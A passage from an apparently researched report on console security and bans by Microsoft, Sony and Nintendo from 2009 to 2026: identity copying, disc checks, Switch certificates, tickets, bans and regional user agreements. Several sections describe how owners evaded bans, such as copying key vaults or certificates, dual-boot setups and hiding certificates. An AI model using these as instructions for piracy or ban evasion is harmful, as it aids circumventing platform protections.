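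Some people sold key vaults, and a user of the repair website iFixit advised owners of modified consoles to buy a new key vault. As late as July 2023, chriswhit (2023), in *jtag interest*, offered a modified Xbox 360 on a collectors' forum and said he was about to install a key vault "that hasn't been banned". These posts show that a trade existed, but not how large it was or what an identity cost. The 2023 offer also suggests that Microsoft was still enforcing old bans, since otherwise an unbanned key vault would not have been a selling point.

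Copying a key vault leaves the original in place, so two consoles can present the same identity. A server can detect this without trusting either console, for example when both are online at once. Digital Trends reported that some users thought this could get both consoles banned. The risk was greater for people who bought a key vault, because they couldn't know how many others had bought the same one. An honest buyer of a used console could also lose access if the seller had copied its key vault before the sale and someone later used the copy.

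Some owners got back onto Xbox Live without copying an identity. In April 2011, SiliconANGLE's *Banned XBox'ers Allowed Back onto XBox Live* reported that some banned consoles could connect again after their owners installed an update file from a game's fan forum. An update should have made no difference if the servers only checked each console against a list of banned identities, so the check probably also depended on the console's software version, or else Microsoft had made a mistake with that version.

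The key vault could also hold a marker that, unlike a ban from Xbox Live, stopped a console from playing games at all. Tom's Hardware's *Console repairer encounters Xbox 360 that Microsoft banned over 'bad debt'* describes a console with a "bad debt" marker, whose first buyer had possibly agreed to pay in monthly instalments and then stopped. The marker blocked games even for a later owner who owed nothing. An expert from Microsoft's MVP programme, which recognises outside specialists, said that a later system update removed the restriction.

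### New disc checks

Microsoft also made copied discs easier to detect. Around 2011, some games began using extra checks that modders called AP2.5, short for "anti-piracy 2.5". According to modders, the console made the drive take further measurements of the physical disc, and the results had to match those of a genuine copy.

icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 1* explains how the console divided this work. The operating system's kernel communicated with the drive, while the hypervisor created the challenges and checked the answers. Firmware written for the older checks lacked the new answers, so a copied game that had once worked could now fail, and the failure could give Microsoft evidence for a ban.

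A new disc format followed in 2011. It had improved challenges and stored data beyond the normal limits of a DVD, which made copying harder and increased the space for a game from 6.8 to 7.9 gigabytes. Microsoft's system updates restored the official firmware on altered drives, and drive makers closed the openings that modders had used. Eventually, modders had to drill into a chip on some drives to install their own firmware.

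These measures worked against altered drives but not against an altered hypervisor. An owner who controlled the console's hypervisor could remove the comparison, making any measurement of the disc irrelevant. Microsoft was making the cheaper modification harder just as more owners gained access to the more powerful one.

### Sony's bans of early 2011

Sony had a more serious problem with the PlayStation 3, because a hacker had published the console's signing key. Sony first sued hackers, sought restraining orders and forced websites to remove files, as Caoili (2011) reported, while pirated copies of its new game *Killzone 3* were already circulating. Sony accused more than 100 people of copyright infringement, according to The Register's *Sony threatens to ban PS3 jailbreakers from network* (2011).

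On February 16, 2011, Sony threatened to ban anyone who used a "circumvention device" or ran unauthorised or pirated software on a PlayStation 3. In its *Official Statement Regarding PS3 Circumvention Devices and Pirated Software*, Sony said they would permanently lose access through their console to the PlayStation Network and to Qriocity, its music and film service. Sony also said that breaking the software licence voided the console's guarantee. Owners could avoid a ban by immediately removing the devices and deleting the software.

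Some owners then received personal warnings. GamingBolt's *Sony to ban hacked PS3 users* (2011) reproduced an email telling its recipient that a device or unauthorised software "currently resides on" their console. Owners who ignored the warning reportedly received a second message saying Sony had permanently ended their access. By February 18, Digital Digest's *PS3 Jailbreak Users Being Banned On PSN* (2011) was reporting the first lifetime bans.

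Sony's procedure was fairer than Microsoft's had been in 2009, because an owner who had experimented with custom software, or unknowingly bought a modified console, could restore it in time to avoid a ban. But a warning also helps modders, because someone testing a way to hide custom software would learn from the email that it had failed and could try again without having a console banned. Riot's reason for delaying bans applies even more to a warning, which carries no penalty.

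Reports differed on whether Sony banned consoles or accounts. Digital Digest wrote that Sony was banning user accounts, but Sony's statement described "identifying PlayStation 3 systems" that broke the rules and ending their ability to connect, which is a console ban. The emails also referred to access through the owner's PlayStation 3. Sony may have acted against some accounts as well, but its own wording is better evidence of the general policy.

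The PlayStation 3 originally had an official option to install Linux, which Sony later removed, citing security reasons. Computerwoche's *Hack your PS3 forfeit PlayStation Network access* pointed out that Sony's warning did not address people who hacked the console to get this option back. Sony's ban on circumvention devices and unauthorised software appeared to cover them too, even if they had no interest in piracy.

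Several readers of Techdirt's *Hackers Claim They Can Unban Banned PS3s While Banning Unmodded PS3s* (2011) accepted that Sony could keep modified consoles off its network, but objected to the lawsuits and to the removal of Linux support, which buyers had paid for. One had bought the console partly to record television under Linux. Another suggested that such owners should have kept the older system software. A third replied that Sony had advertised both Linux and online play, and that owners now had to choose between them.

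The same article relayed a claim that hackers could unban PlayStation 3s and cause Sony to ban unmodified ones. Techdirt questioned whether the claim was accurate. A reader guessed that the hackers were replacing one console's ID with another's, probably that of an unsuspecting owner. This would explain both parts of the claim. If a server accepts a copied ID, a modified console can connect under a stranger's identity, and when Sony detects the modification, it bans the stranger's console.

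Neither the claim nor the guess shows how often this happened. If the guess was right, Sony's system had a worse flaw than Microsoft's, because an attacker who could learn or guess a console's ID without access to the console could target strangers. The known method on the Xbox 360 required secrets from inside another console, so an attacker usually needed that console or a copy of its key vault.

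Sony later issued a similar warning, which The Escapist reported after the Sony Entertainment Network had replaced Qriocity. This time, Sony said owners of consoles with pirated software "may" lose access permanently. The Escapist took this to mean that owners still had time to remove custom firmware before the bans began.

### The plan for a daily check

Bans by Microsoft and Sony mattered only to owners who wanted to go online. In 2013 Microsoft planned to make all owners of its new console, the Xbox One, connect regularly to keep playing games. It unveiled the console in May and announced that players could play offline for up to 24 hours on their main console, or for one hour if they signed in on another console to use their game library. After that, the console would stop playing games until it connected to Microsoft again.

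The rule was part of a plan for licensing games. When Microsoft later withdrew the rule, Don Mattrick, who ran the Xbox business, explained that players would now have to keep the disc in the drive. *Microsoft reverses stance on 24-hour check-in, used games for Xbox One* (Keefer, 2013) reproduces his statement. The original plan had evidently let people play an installed game without its disc. The console would then have needed a way to check whether the owner had sold or given away the game, and a daily connection would have provided one.

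The same rule would have made console bans much stronger. If Microsoft had refused to renew an Xbox One's permission, the console would have stopped playing all games within a day. The expiring licences proposed for AI chips would work the same way.

But the console's own software would have had to enforce the limit. An owner who controlled that software, as many modders did on the Xbox 360, could have removed the clock along with the other checks. The rule would then have restricted only people with unmodified consoles. It could have worked against modders only if the new hardware prevented them from taking control of the software.

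Chang's *Xbox 180* (2013) reported that fans and analysts objected to both the connection requirement and the restrictions on used games. Mattrick had said that people who did not want to play online should buy an Xbox 360, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft Raises The White Flag Over Xbox One Policies* (2013). That did not help people who wanted the new games but lacked a reliable connection. Even people with good connections would have depended on Microsoft's servers. In April 2011, Sony had shut down the PlayStation Network for weeks after a break-in, but its customers could still play games from discs. Under the planned rules, an outage of that length would have made games unplayable on an Xbox One after the first day, unless Microsoft found a way to suspend the check.

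Microsoft withdrew the plan on June 19, 2013, before the console went on sale. "There is no 24 hour connection requirement," Mattrick wrote in the announcement, as quoted in *Microsoft abandons Xbox One online check and game sharing restrictions* (Chester, 2013). Owners would have to connect once to set up a new console, and could then play games from discs without ever going online again. They could also lend and resell discs as before. Microsoft put a notice on its old policy page that some of the details were no longer accurate, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft reverses course on Internet connection and used game policies* (2013).

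Mattrick gave customer feedback as the reason, writing that people had told Microsoft how much they valued lending and reselling games, and "the freedom to play offline, for any length of time", according to MP1st. Gaudiosi (2013), in *Microsoft Xbox*, also attributed the reversal to fierce criticism online. Competition probably contributed. Gaming Age (2013) noted that the revised disc rules matched those of Sony's PlayStation 4, so buyers who disliked the original plan had an obvious alternative.

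Some customers lost planned benefits when Microsoft withdrew the whole arrangement. Gaming Age reported that Microsoft had dropped "Family Sharing", a feature for sharing games, and Mattrick said that people would not be able to share or resell downloaded games. A buyer with a dependable connection might have preferred the original plan. Microsoft could perhaps have offered daily checks only to people who wanted these features.

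Microsoft kept the initial connection, which Gaming Age said was for authenticating the console, so the company could still check every new Xbox One once. After that, Microsoft could block an owner from Xbox Live, but it no longer had a timer that would stop games from working offline.

### What an Xbox One proves to Xbox Live

The Xbox One kept a design that made its reports harder to falsify. Tony Chen, one of its security architects, joined the original Xbox Live team in 2000 and began working against piracy and cheating in 2011, according to Microsoft's *Tony Chen*. He explained the design publicly in 2019. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), he started from the idea that a console's security system has to treat the owner as the attacker, whereas a PC's protects the owner from attackers.

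Chen's team therefore trusted only the main processor chip, whose circuits were too small to alter cheaply. They assumed that an owner could attach equipment to any of the chip's pins and read or replace anything in the memory, flash storage, disc drive or hard disk. They aimed to make a modification cost more than ten games, or about $600, so that piracy would not be worthwhile for an ordinary player. They did not try to stop a laboratory with unlimited money.

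A security processor inside the main chip controls start-up. As each program starts, the processor stores a hash of it in registers like those of a PC's TPM. Remote attestation requires this kind of evidence. The processor also prevents the owner from returning to older software and makes each key available only at the stage that needs it.

The console had to show Xbox Live that it was genuine and in a secure state, according to a reader's summary of a later conference talk in crtasm's discussion thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*. The reader added that Microsoft's servers could tell whether a console had installed a particular update. Microsoft could therefore fix a flaw and then refuse consoles that still had it. A forum comment is a weak source for how Microsoft's private servers work, but this one fits the hardware that Chen described. Xbox Live also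 issues signed tokens to authenticate devices as well as users, according to *Xbox Live security tokens (XSTS tokens)* on Xbox One Research, a wiki run by independent researchers.

The new design also made identities harder to copy. On the Xbox 360, anyone who took control of the system software could get the keys in the key vault. On the Xbox One, only code running on the security processor appears able to use the equivalent keys, according to Xbox One Research's *Platform Security processor (AMD PSP)*. The rest of the console can request an operation that needs a key without having access to the key itself. Microsoft also tied some permissions to the chip. The signed certificate that turns a console into a developer's machine contains the chip's own ID, so a copy does not work on another console, according to Xbox One Research's *Devkits*.

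Chen (2019) claimed in the abstract of his talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, that in almost six years nobody had cracked the Xbox One to enable piracy or cheating. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but outsiders also found the console unusually difficult. Researchers later extracted decrypted games and published a partial exploit. One of the exploit's developers wrote in the discussion started by crtasm that he did not consider it a proper hack because it had not compromised the main operating system.

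The full break came in 2026, when Markus Gaasedelen disturbed the chip's power supply twice at precise moments and took control of the security processor's first program, which is permanently written into the chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* called this the first successful attack at that level in roughly 12 years. According to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), Gaasedelen says Microsoft cannot patch the flaw. Because the attack gives access to the security processor, it may also make identities copyable again on the affected consoles.

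Gaasedelen attacked the original 2013 model, and Microsoft had added further protections to later hardware. The reader who summarised his talk thought an owner could now run altered software that servers would struggle to detect, but the servers could still recognise the console as a 2013 model. Microsoft could then apply stricter checks to those machines or refuse them altogether, but refusing them would also cut off owners who had never modified their consoles.

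## 2017 to 2024: Nintendo checks each console and each copy of a game

The Xbox One gave Microsoft's servers good evidence of which console was connecting. Nintendo's 3DS, a handheld console of the same period, gave much weaker evidence. Its requests carried no certificate unique to the console, and owners could copy the identifying data from a game card and share it with strangers. Nintendo banned 3DS consoles anyway, with mixed results. For the Switch, released in March 2017, Nintendo gave every console and every game card its own signed certificate and tied each downloaded game to one console and one account.

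### Bans on the 3DS

In February 2015, more than ten members of a hacking forum reported that they had played copied games online from flash cartridges and could no longer play any games online, even games they had bought. They could still use the eShop, Nintendo's download shop. Their consoles showed an error code that usually meant a connection problem, but Nintendo's support staff told callers that they had been banned and that staff could not lift the ban, according to Nintendo Life (2015).

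Each 3DS game card had a header, a block of data that worked rather like the serial number on a PC game. A reader of the article wrote that the banned players had all used public headers, which somebody had copied from real cards and posted online. To Nintendo, hundreds of people would have appeared to be playing the same copy at once. A reader's comment is weak evidence, but it explains how Nintendo could detect copies without inspecting anyone's console. It also explains why many other people were still playing copied games online without being banned, since a header that only one person used would not have stood out.

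The next bans came after copies of *Pokémon Sun* and *Pokémon Moon* leaked online in early November 2016, before the games went on sale. People who played the leaked copies online soon reported bans. This time the message said openly that Nintendo had restricted the device, and Siliconera reported that the same message appeared even when owners tried to visit the eShop.

Nintendo banned a larger wave of consoles in 2017. It told Kotaku (*Nintendo Bans A Bunch Of Hacked 3DSes*) that their users had modified them, played unauthorised versions of games "and/or" connected to its game servers in breach of its terms. The wording left it unclear whether custom system software alone was enough for a ban. Many affected owners admitted to installing such software, and some admitted to piracy. Others said they had done nothing, but Kotaku could not verify this.

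The ban applied to the console, not the owner's Nintendo account, according to COGconnected's *Nintendo 3DS Users Suddenly Noticed Their Online Features Disabled*. Owners lost online play and their friends lists, and *Nintendo Bans Multiple Hacked 3DS Devices* adds that apps such as YouTube and Netflix stopped working. The eShop stayed open, so owners of banned consoles could still buy games.

Some owners got round the ban by switching to another 3DS. Others kept using the banned one and sent Nintendo a fake token, which worked until Nintendo banned them again, according to *Inside Nintendo’s “perfect” method for detecting online Switch piracy*, an Ars Technica article copied to the NeoGAF forum.

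### The Switch's boot flaw

In January 2018 Team Xecuter, a group known for breaking console security, promised a product that would run copied games on any Switch, with any system version, and be "completely future proof". TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Switch Piracy is “Unstoppable”* recounts the excitement that followed. The promise was credible because no update could repair the flaw in the Switch's start-up code that Kate Temkin disclosed that spring. Temkin told The Register, in *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018), that she had planned to publish the details on June 15 but released them in April after somebody else made the flaw public.

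The hacker group fail0verflow had found the same flaw independently. The group pointed out in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* that an owner could start Linux from a memory card, leave the console's built-in storage untouched, and later restart in Nintendo's system. That system would contain no trace of what had happened, so Nintendo could not count on its software to detect the attack.

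The flaw also endangered the secrets that identify a console. The Switch's processor has an isolated area called TrustZone, with its own memory, where Nintendo's cryptographic functions run. Nintendo wanted TrustZone to keep its keys sealed even if an attacker took over the whole operating system, according to *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (Roussel-Tarbouriech, Menard and colleagues, 2019). An attacker who controls the start-up code gets in before this protection is in place. SciresM, a member of Temkin's group ReSwitched, praised Nintendo's work on security but called the then-current hardware "completely compromised", according to Nintendo Life (2018).

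Nintendo therefore could not trust the software on these consoles or assume that the secrets stored on them were safe. It could still rely on its own signatures, because an owner with full control of a Switch could read, copy or delete a signed record but could not create a new one.

### The first Switch bans

In May 2018 Shiny Quagsire, a well-known developer of homemade Switch software, found that Nintendo had banned one of his consoles. The eShop, online play, friends and posting all stopped working on it, but it still received news and game updates, according to Nintendo Everything's *Nintendo starts banning Switch hackers from accessing online services*. Nintendo told him that he had violated the licence agreement and that it would not lift the ban.

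He said he had never hacked this particular Switch. TechRadar's *Nintendo Switch hackers are being banned from online services* concluded that Nintendo had banned his account, which would affect every Switch he owned. Ubergizmo (2018) suggested that Nintendo might have traced the devices linked to him.

The second explanation fits better. The error message referred to "this console", and GameDaily.biz's *What's News* later pointed out that the servers check the console before the account, so a console ban applies whoever signs in. Nintendo can also see which consoles an account has used, because each sign-in includes the console's certificate. If Nintendo used these records against Quagsire, it banned a console because of who owned it, without evidence that anyone had modified it, though only he could say whether it was unmodified.

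### Four steps to get online

SciresM described the whole system in a Reddit post in June 2018. He had studied the console's software, so he could see exactly what the console sent to Nintendo, but he had to infer what the servers did with it. *Application Authorization (Switch/3DS)*, a wiki user page by ScotttheAnimator1979, is the fullest restatement of his description. Pretendo Network, a volunteer project that builds replacements for Nintendo's servers, has independently documented many of the same messages.

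The console first contacts a test server to check that it has an internet connection. It then requests a device token, a temporary signed pass that gives it access to Nintendo's other servers. The server that issues the token accepts the request only if it includes a valid device certificate, which identifies the console.

The server replies with a random challenge, which according to Pretendo expires after a minute. The console combines the challenge with the name of the service it is requesting, the version of its keys and a code for its system version. It computes a short check value over all of this, using a key that only TrustZone should be able to produce, and sends the result back. If the value is correct and Nintendo has not banned the console, the server issues a 24-hour token for that service. A banned console gets an error message.

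This exchange resembles remote attestation, but the request that Pretendo documents contains no fingerprint of the running programs. The console sends its system version and proves that it has the matching key, so modified software with access to that key can send the same response as Nintendo's software.

The third step is an ordinary account sign-in, which lets Nintendo block an account separately from a console. In the fourth step, the console requests a token for the particular game by sending its device token, the game's title and version, and proof that the owner has a legitimate copy. The console cannot reach the game's servers without this game token.

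Game tokens also last 24 hours, so a newly banned console would have no valid tokens within a day, even if the servers kept accepting those already issued. Microsoft's abandoned plan for the Xbox One used the same interval, but that console would have stopped playing games altogether, while a Switch without a token loses only online play.

### Certificates and tickets

Every Switch receives its device certificate in the factory. According to press accounts of SciresM's post, the certificate is stored in TrustZone, but Pretendo says it is in an area of the console's storage reserved for factory data. Both could be right if the storage holds an encrypted copy and TrustZone holds the key that decrypts it. Nobody can forge a certificate because Nintendo signs each one. Pretendo says the only way to get one is to buy a Switch and extract its certificate.

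Nintendo also writes a unique, signed certificate to each physical game card. Part of the certificate is encrypted, including which game the card contains. The 3DS servers had no good way to stop people from using one game's header with another game. SciresM wrote that on the Switch, Nintendo can check that the certificate comes from an authorised card for the right title. Nintendo can also link a card to a person if the buyer claims loyalty points for the game, because this registers the card to their account.

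For a downloaded game, the proof is a ticket that names the game, the console that may play it and the account that bought it. Nintendo signs all three together. The console encrypts the ticket before sending it so that only Nintendo can read it.

If a game has no valid ticket, the console's system software sends a special request reporting that it has no certificate for the game. Pretendo writes that on an ordinary Switch this can happen only if someone installed the game by unofficial means, and that the request leads to a ban. An owner who controls the software could suppress the report, but would still get no token for the game because the console would have no proof to send.

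### A copied download and a copied card

Suppose Anna buys a game from the eShop. Her ticket names the game, her console and her account. Ben copies the game and the ticket to his own modified Switch, where the game runs offline. When he tries to play online, his device certificate identifies his console and he signs in to his own account. His console then sends Anna's ticket. The signature is genuine, but the ticket names her console while the connection comes from his. The server refuses to issue a token and can ban his console immediately. According to SciresM, the server can also compare the account in the ticket with the account that is signing in.

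If Ben changed the ticket to name his own console, the signature would no longer match. His remaining option is to present Anna's console certificate along with her ticket, much as banned Xbox 360 owners presented another console's identity. To do that, he needs secrets from inside her Switch, and Nintendo may notice that her console seems to be in two places at once.

A copied card is harder to detect. Clara buys a game card, copies it and gives the copy to David, who runs it on a modified Switch. His console sends the server the certificate from her card, which is genuine and matches the game. The certificate can't be tied to one console, because people are allowed to lend and resell cards, so it passes the server's check the first time David connects.

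Nintendo can detect the copy if David and Clara are both online with the same certificate at the same time. A single card cannot be in two consoles, so at least one player must have a copy. If David plays in June and Clara in July, however, the records look the same as if the card had changed hands. Even when Nintendo notices an overlap, the certificate alone does not show which player has the original.

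Nintendo can respond by banning the certificate, which keeps the card and all its copies offline. It was doing so by June 20, 2018, when SciresM posted the error message that a banned card produces. Team Xecuter's product had gone on sale two days earlier. CGMagazine (2018) reported that in some cases Nintendo had banned the card but not the console.

Banning the card spares a console whose owner may be innocent, but the card may have a new owner by then. Game Developer's *Following hardware exploit, Nintendo bans Switch consoles with pirated games* (2018) described fears about buying used games. A NeoGAF member thought Nintendo would act only when hundreds of people used one certificate at once, which would protect most buyers. But he admitted that anyone who bought the original card after a piracy group had copied and shared it would look just like the pirates. On the Switch 2, buyers of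 used cards did lose access this way.

### What "perfectly prevents" covers

SciresM wrote that for digital games, "Nintendo actually perfectly prevents online piracy here", as quoted in *Nintendo’s Method for Detecting Online Switch Piracy*. GamesIndustry.biz's headline, *New security measure from Nintendo 'perfectly prevents' digital piracy on the Switch*, left out the word "online", which made his claim sound broader than it was. Ben can still finish his copied game offline without ever contacting Nintendo. For cards, SciresM wrote only that sharing their certificates "should be fairly detectable".

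Within its limits, the claim is strong because it does not depend on the console being unmodified or reporting accurately. A Switch owner who rewrites all the software on the console still cannot produce a valid ticket. Microsoft's tests of Xbox 360 drives did depend on the console in this way.

The claim depends on Nintendo keeping its signing key secret, which Sony failed to do on the PlayStation 3, and on each device certificate being sent by the console it belongs to. An owner can extract the certificate from a Switch with the boot flaw, so the second assumption holds only as long as copying a certificate isn't worth the effort. It usually isn't, because each certificate comes from a Switch that somebody had to buy, and a ban on a shared certificate cuts off everyone who uses it.

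SciresM also could not see how strictly Nintendo applied the checks. He showed that the servers receive enough information to detect every copied download, but Nintendo may not have banned every console with one. The error codes for banned consoles and banned cards confirm that Nintendo used the system, but they don't show how many offenders it missed.

The checks did not stop people from obtaining copies. Slashdot's *Inside the Messy, Dark Side of Nintendo Switch Piracy* reproduces part of a Motherboard investigation from November 2018, five months after SciresM's post. Pirates told Motherboard that they often got early copies of games from Nintendo's own eShop, using homemade PC software that communicated with its servers. Nintendo intentionally made some files available to anyone before the release date, but they were encrypted, so the pirates still needed a key to make the game playable.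 Once they had it, anyone with a modified console could play the game offline.

### How owners avoided a ban

The simplest method was to stay offline. TorrentFreak thought being confined to single-player games was a real punishment for most people and would keep piracy from regaining its old popularity. But several NeoGAF users who read its article expected most pirates to play offline anyway, especially as Nintendo was starting to charge for online play.

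Others kept two consoles, a modified one for copied games and an unmodified one for playing online. A commenter on *Inside Nintendo’s “perfect” method for detecting online Switch piracy* wrote that pirates were buying Switches without accessories on eBay for $150, less than the price of three games. Another joked that Nintendo had found a way to make pirates buy its console twice. Nintendo earns nothing directly from the sale of a used Switch, but the second console gives its owner a working online account and a reason to buy games for it.

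An owner could also keep two systems on one console, as fail0verflow had suggested, with Nintendo's system in the built-in storage and a modified one on a memory card. This is cheaper than buying a second Switch but riskier, because both systems run on the same hardware and can use the same device certificate. A single accidental connection from the modified system can get the whole console banned. Owners of the first Xbox ran a similar risk when they forgot to switch off their modchips.

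To guard against such accidents, some owners hid the console's certificate from the modified system. Nintendo's server rejects any connection without a certificate, as Pretendo's documentation shows, so the console cannot send Nintendo evidence of the modification. It also cannot use any of Nintendo's protected services, so the owner has in effect banned the console, though unlike Nintendo's ban, this one can be undone.

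None of these methods let people play copied downloads online. They kept piracy separate from online play, and that separation was most of what Nintendo's checks could enforce.

### Later checks and bans

Nintendo soon extended the ticket check to the 3DS. According to ScotttheAnimator1979, the software update of July 30, 2018 made the console send the ticket when it downloaded a game from Nintendo's servers. The update targeted freeShop, a program that let users download games from those servers without paying. Custom system software could turn off the signature check on the 3DS itself but not the check on the server, and a console that failed the server's check risked a ban. The check covered only some titles at first, and later all commercial games. Nintendo could tighten the rules on a seven-year-old console without changing its hardware.

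Nintendo also kept changing the Switch's keys. From system version 5.0.0, a console could get a device token only if it had the key for the version it reported running. Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues describe how version 6.2.0 then added protections that kept modders from getting the new keys. Modified consoles could run older software indefinitely, but the server can require an outdated console to update. After each update, the modders' software did not work with the latest system for some time.

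The messages that owners saw did not always make it clear that they had been banned. Nintendo's support page *Error Codes* lists two codes for a permanent ban for breaching the user agreement, for example through fraudulent transactions. The message on the console says that Nintendo has restricted its use of online services. A third code means a temporary ban, according to Nintendo's *Error Code*, but its message says only that network services are temporarily unavailable and asks the owner to try again later. According to Pretendo, the server response "This device might be broken" also means a ban. An owner who has done nothing wrong may therefore not know that there is a ban to dispute.

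From version 9.0.0, copying a card's certificate was no longer enough to play online. The game-token server now sent a fresh challenge that the console could answer only with the card inserted, according to Pretendo Network, which recorded one of these exchanges in September 2021. In the earlier example, David would have failed this test with only Clara's certificate.

From version 15.0.0, the console stopped sending a ticket for downloaded games and instead requested a licence token from another Nintendo server, which Pretendo says manages the right to play each purchased game. Nintendo could now check its own records each time rather than rely on a document stored in the console, so Ben's copy of Anna's ticket would no longer help him online.

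Nintendo could not move cards to the same system without stopping owners from lending and reselling them, because a card has to work in any Switch and for any account. Nintendo redesigned the card challenge in version 19.0.0, but in principle a copy would still pass if it contained everything the original uses to answer the challenge. Nintendo would again have to notice that two consoles were using the same card.

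## 2025 and 2026: Switch 2 bans and owners banned by mistake

Nintendo released the Switch 2 on June 5, 2025, and by June 16 owners were reporting the first bans. They had used the MIG Flash, a flash cartridge formerly called the MIG Switch, which can hold copies of many game cards on one memory card. Each copy keeps the unique ID of the card it came from, so on the original Switch Nintendo mainly detected copies by noticing when two consoles were using the same ID. On the Switch 2, it seems to have found a way to recognise the cartridge itself.

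### The MIG Flash bans

Early reports suggested that the cartridge would not work on the new console. The cartridge's makers then released a firmware update that apparently got past whatever checks Nintendo had added, according to Tom's Hardware's *After just 12 days, Nintendo is already nuking Switch 2 console accounts* (2025). Even with the update, the cartridge played only original Switch games. This was still true in September 2026, when Parreno (2026) wrote in *Did Nintendo Ban Your Switch 2 This Weekend?* that nobody had yet jailbroken the Switch 2 (taken control of its system software).

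The bans began within days of the update. A user called SwitchTools wrote on X that Nintendo had banned their "Switch 2 test" after it ran copies of their own cartridges. They posted a photo of a stack of games with a handwritten note as proof of ownership. Several Reddit users told similar stories. On the original Switch, Nintendo generally left such people alone, according to Android Authority's *Nintendo is banning Switch 2 users for piracy* (2025). On the Switch 2, inserting the cartridge and trying to load a game could lead to a ban even if the game did not start. Nintendo banned the consoles but not their owners' accounts.

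The press reports contained no explanation from Nintendo, so any account of the detection method is a guess based on what owners described. Duplicate card IDs could explain some of the bans, since an owner with several consoles might use the original card in one and the copy in another. SwitchTools probably had more than one console, because they described the banned one as a test console. But duplicate IDs would not explain a ban after a game failed to load. De Meo concluded in *Nintendo Swiftly Wields the Ban Hammer Against Switch 2 Flashcart Users* that Nintendo could detect the cartridge regardless of which game was on it.

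The console's system software may have detected something unusual in the cartridge's responses and reported it. Unlike owners of hacked Xbox 360s, Switch 2 owners could not falsify such a report, because they did not control the system software. The cartridge's makers could still write firmware that imitated a genuine card more closely, but each failed attempt would get another $450 console banned. Almost all the evidence comes from people who lost access, so nobody outside Nintendo knows how many others used the cartridge and stayed online.

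These owners may have broken Nintendo's rules even if they paid for every game. In May 2025, Nintendo had changed its American account agreement to forbid users from circumventing its protections, "including through the use of any hardware or software". A cartridge that imitates a genuine game card fits that description, so most of these bans were probably not false bans. However, the agreement, as quoted by the newsletter Game File, makes an exception for anything the law expressly permits, which might help an owner in a country with a right to make backup copies. Tom's Hardware thought Nintendo might reinstate the consoles, but doubted that it was legally obliged to.

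### What a banned Switch 2 loses

A banned Switch 2 can still play games stored in full on cards, but it can no longer play online, use the GameChat service, buy from the eShop, or download game updates and extra content. Tom's Hardware reports that it also loses access to YouTube and cloud saves.

Sources disagree about whether a banned console can still update its system software. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site that credits its list to IGN, includes updates among the functions a banned console loses. Tom's Hardware wrote that a ban generally does not block updates, but said it needed more verified cases to be sure. This matters to owners who expect to buy games for years, because a later game may need newer system software.

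A ban now also affects games sold in shops. Some Switch 2 games come on a game-key card, which lets the console download the full game but does not contain it. A banned console cannot download the game, so the boxed copy will not run. De Meo pointed out that many of the console's launch games came this way. Even a card with most of the game on it may need a download. A Tom's Hardware reader said, for example, that only about the first 30 minutes of *Hogwarts Legacy* could be played without the download.

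In 2009, by contrast, the owner of a banned Xbox 360 could buy almost any new disc and play it alone. A Switch 2 ban is less restrictive than Microsoft's abandoned daily check would have been, because cards that hold a complete game keep working indefinitely, but a banned console can't play a growing share of the games that shops sell.

Owners of banned consoles do not lose the right to their downloaded games. Nintendo's European store terms tie the licence for a digital product to the buyer's account and let the buyer use the product on a linked device. Owners can therefore play their games on another console if they can afford one. The American price of the Switch 2 rose by $50 to $499 in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nintendo of America puts tariff refunds towards 'customer appreciation' sale*.

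### User agreements by region

The American agreements give Nintendo more power than it has used in these bans. For the original Switch, Nintendo warned that after an update, an unauthorised modification or device "may render the Console and/or Software permanently unusable". Read literally, this means that the owner's modification might accidentally clash with an update and break the console.

Under the Switch 2 agreement, an owner who breaks the restrictions accepts that Nintendo may make the console, its software or both "permanently unusable in whole or in part", according to BGR's *Yes, Nintendo Can Brick Your Switch 2*. The American account agreement of May 2025 has almost the same clause for "the applicable Nintendo device". The banned consoles in these reports still worked offline, despite some headlines about "bricked" consoles.

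Nintendo's European terms are milder than its American ones. TechRadar compared the American and British account agreements and found the British one "less drastic", with restrictions on digital products and where people may use them. The German site Mein-MMO's *Nintendo says your games on Switch may stop working* describes a warning that unauthorised use could make the digital product concerned unusable. According to Spilled's *Nintendo can permanently disable US Switch 2 consoles according to new EULA*, the European text mentions only limits on using online services or applications, not disabling the console.

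An owner can accept these terms without signing or clicking anything. In the Philippines, under Nintendo's *End User License Agreement* for the original Switch, a person agrees by using the console for the first time, so the terms also cover somebody who buys it second-hand. Nintendo requires anyone who changes a Switch 2's region to accept the new region's agreement, so a European who selects the Americas accepts terms in which Nintendo threatens to disable the console.

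Some journalists have attributed the difference to European law. Spilled said consumer protection was probably the reason for the milder wording, and referred in general terms to EU directives on repair and digital goods. The Italian site TecnoAndroid (2026) went further, claiming that the EU prevents Nintendo from blocking a whole console rather than an account, because the buyer owns the device.

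That claim is probably wrong. TecnoAndroid cites no law or court ruling, and the same article includes European buyers among those whose consoles Nintendo had blocked. Nintendo tells owners on its British support site that the error code means the console is permanently banned. Britain is outside the EU, so this page doesn't disprove the claim, but reports of bans elsewhere in Europe also suggest it is wrong.

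The claim seems to confuse disabling a console, which interferes with the buyer's property, with refusing to connect it, which withholds a service. European law may well restrict disabling a console more than refusing to connect it, and a court could still find a particular ban unfair. But the milder contract is not evidence that the EU forbids console bans in general.

In Brazil, São Paulo's consumer protection office, Procon-SP, asked Nintendo to change terms the office considered abusive, according to Warwick, the news editor of Tom's Hardware. HotHardware's *Brazil Sues Nintendo For EULA That Allows It To Brick Switch 2* reported that the office objected, among other things, to Nintendo's power to cancel subscriptions unilaterally and without justification. Despite its headline, the article describes a request, not a lawsuit.

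### Buyers of used cards and consoles

A Reddit user called dmanthey bought four used Switch games through Facebook Marketplace, put them in a Switch 2 and downloaded their updates. Nintendo then banned the console. The buyer later found out that somebody had copied the cards with piracy tools. NeoGAF users had discussed this risk in 2018.

The buyer contacted Nintendo by live chat and sent photos of the cards together with the original sales listing. Nintendo lifted the ban within hours, according to International Business Times Australia's *Nintendo Lifts Wave Of Switch 2 Console Bans After Reported System Fault*. The buyer called the process "fast, painless" and thought Microsoft and Sony handled such complaints less well.

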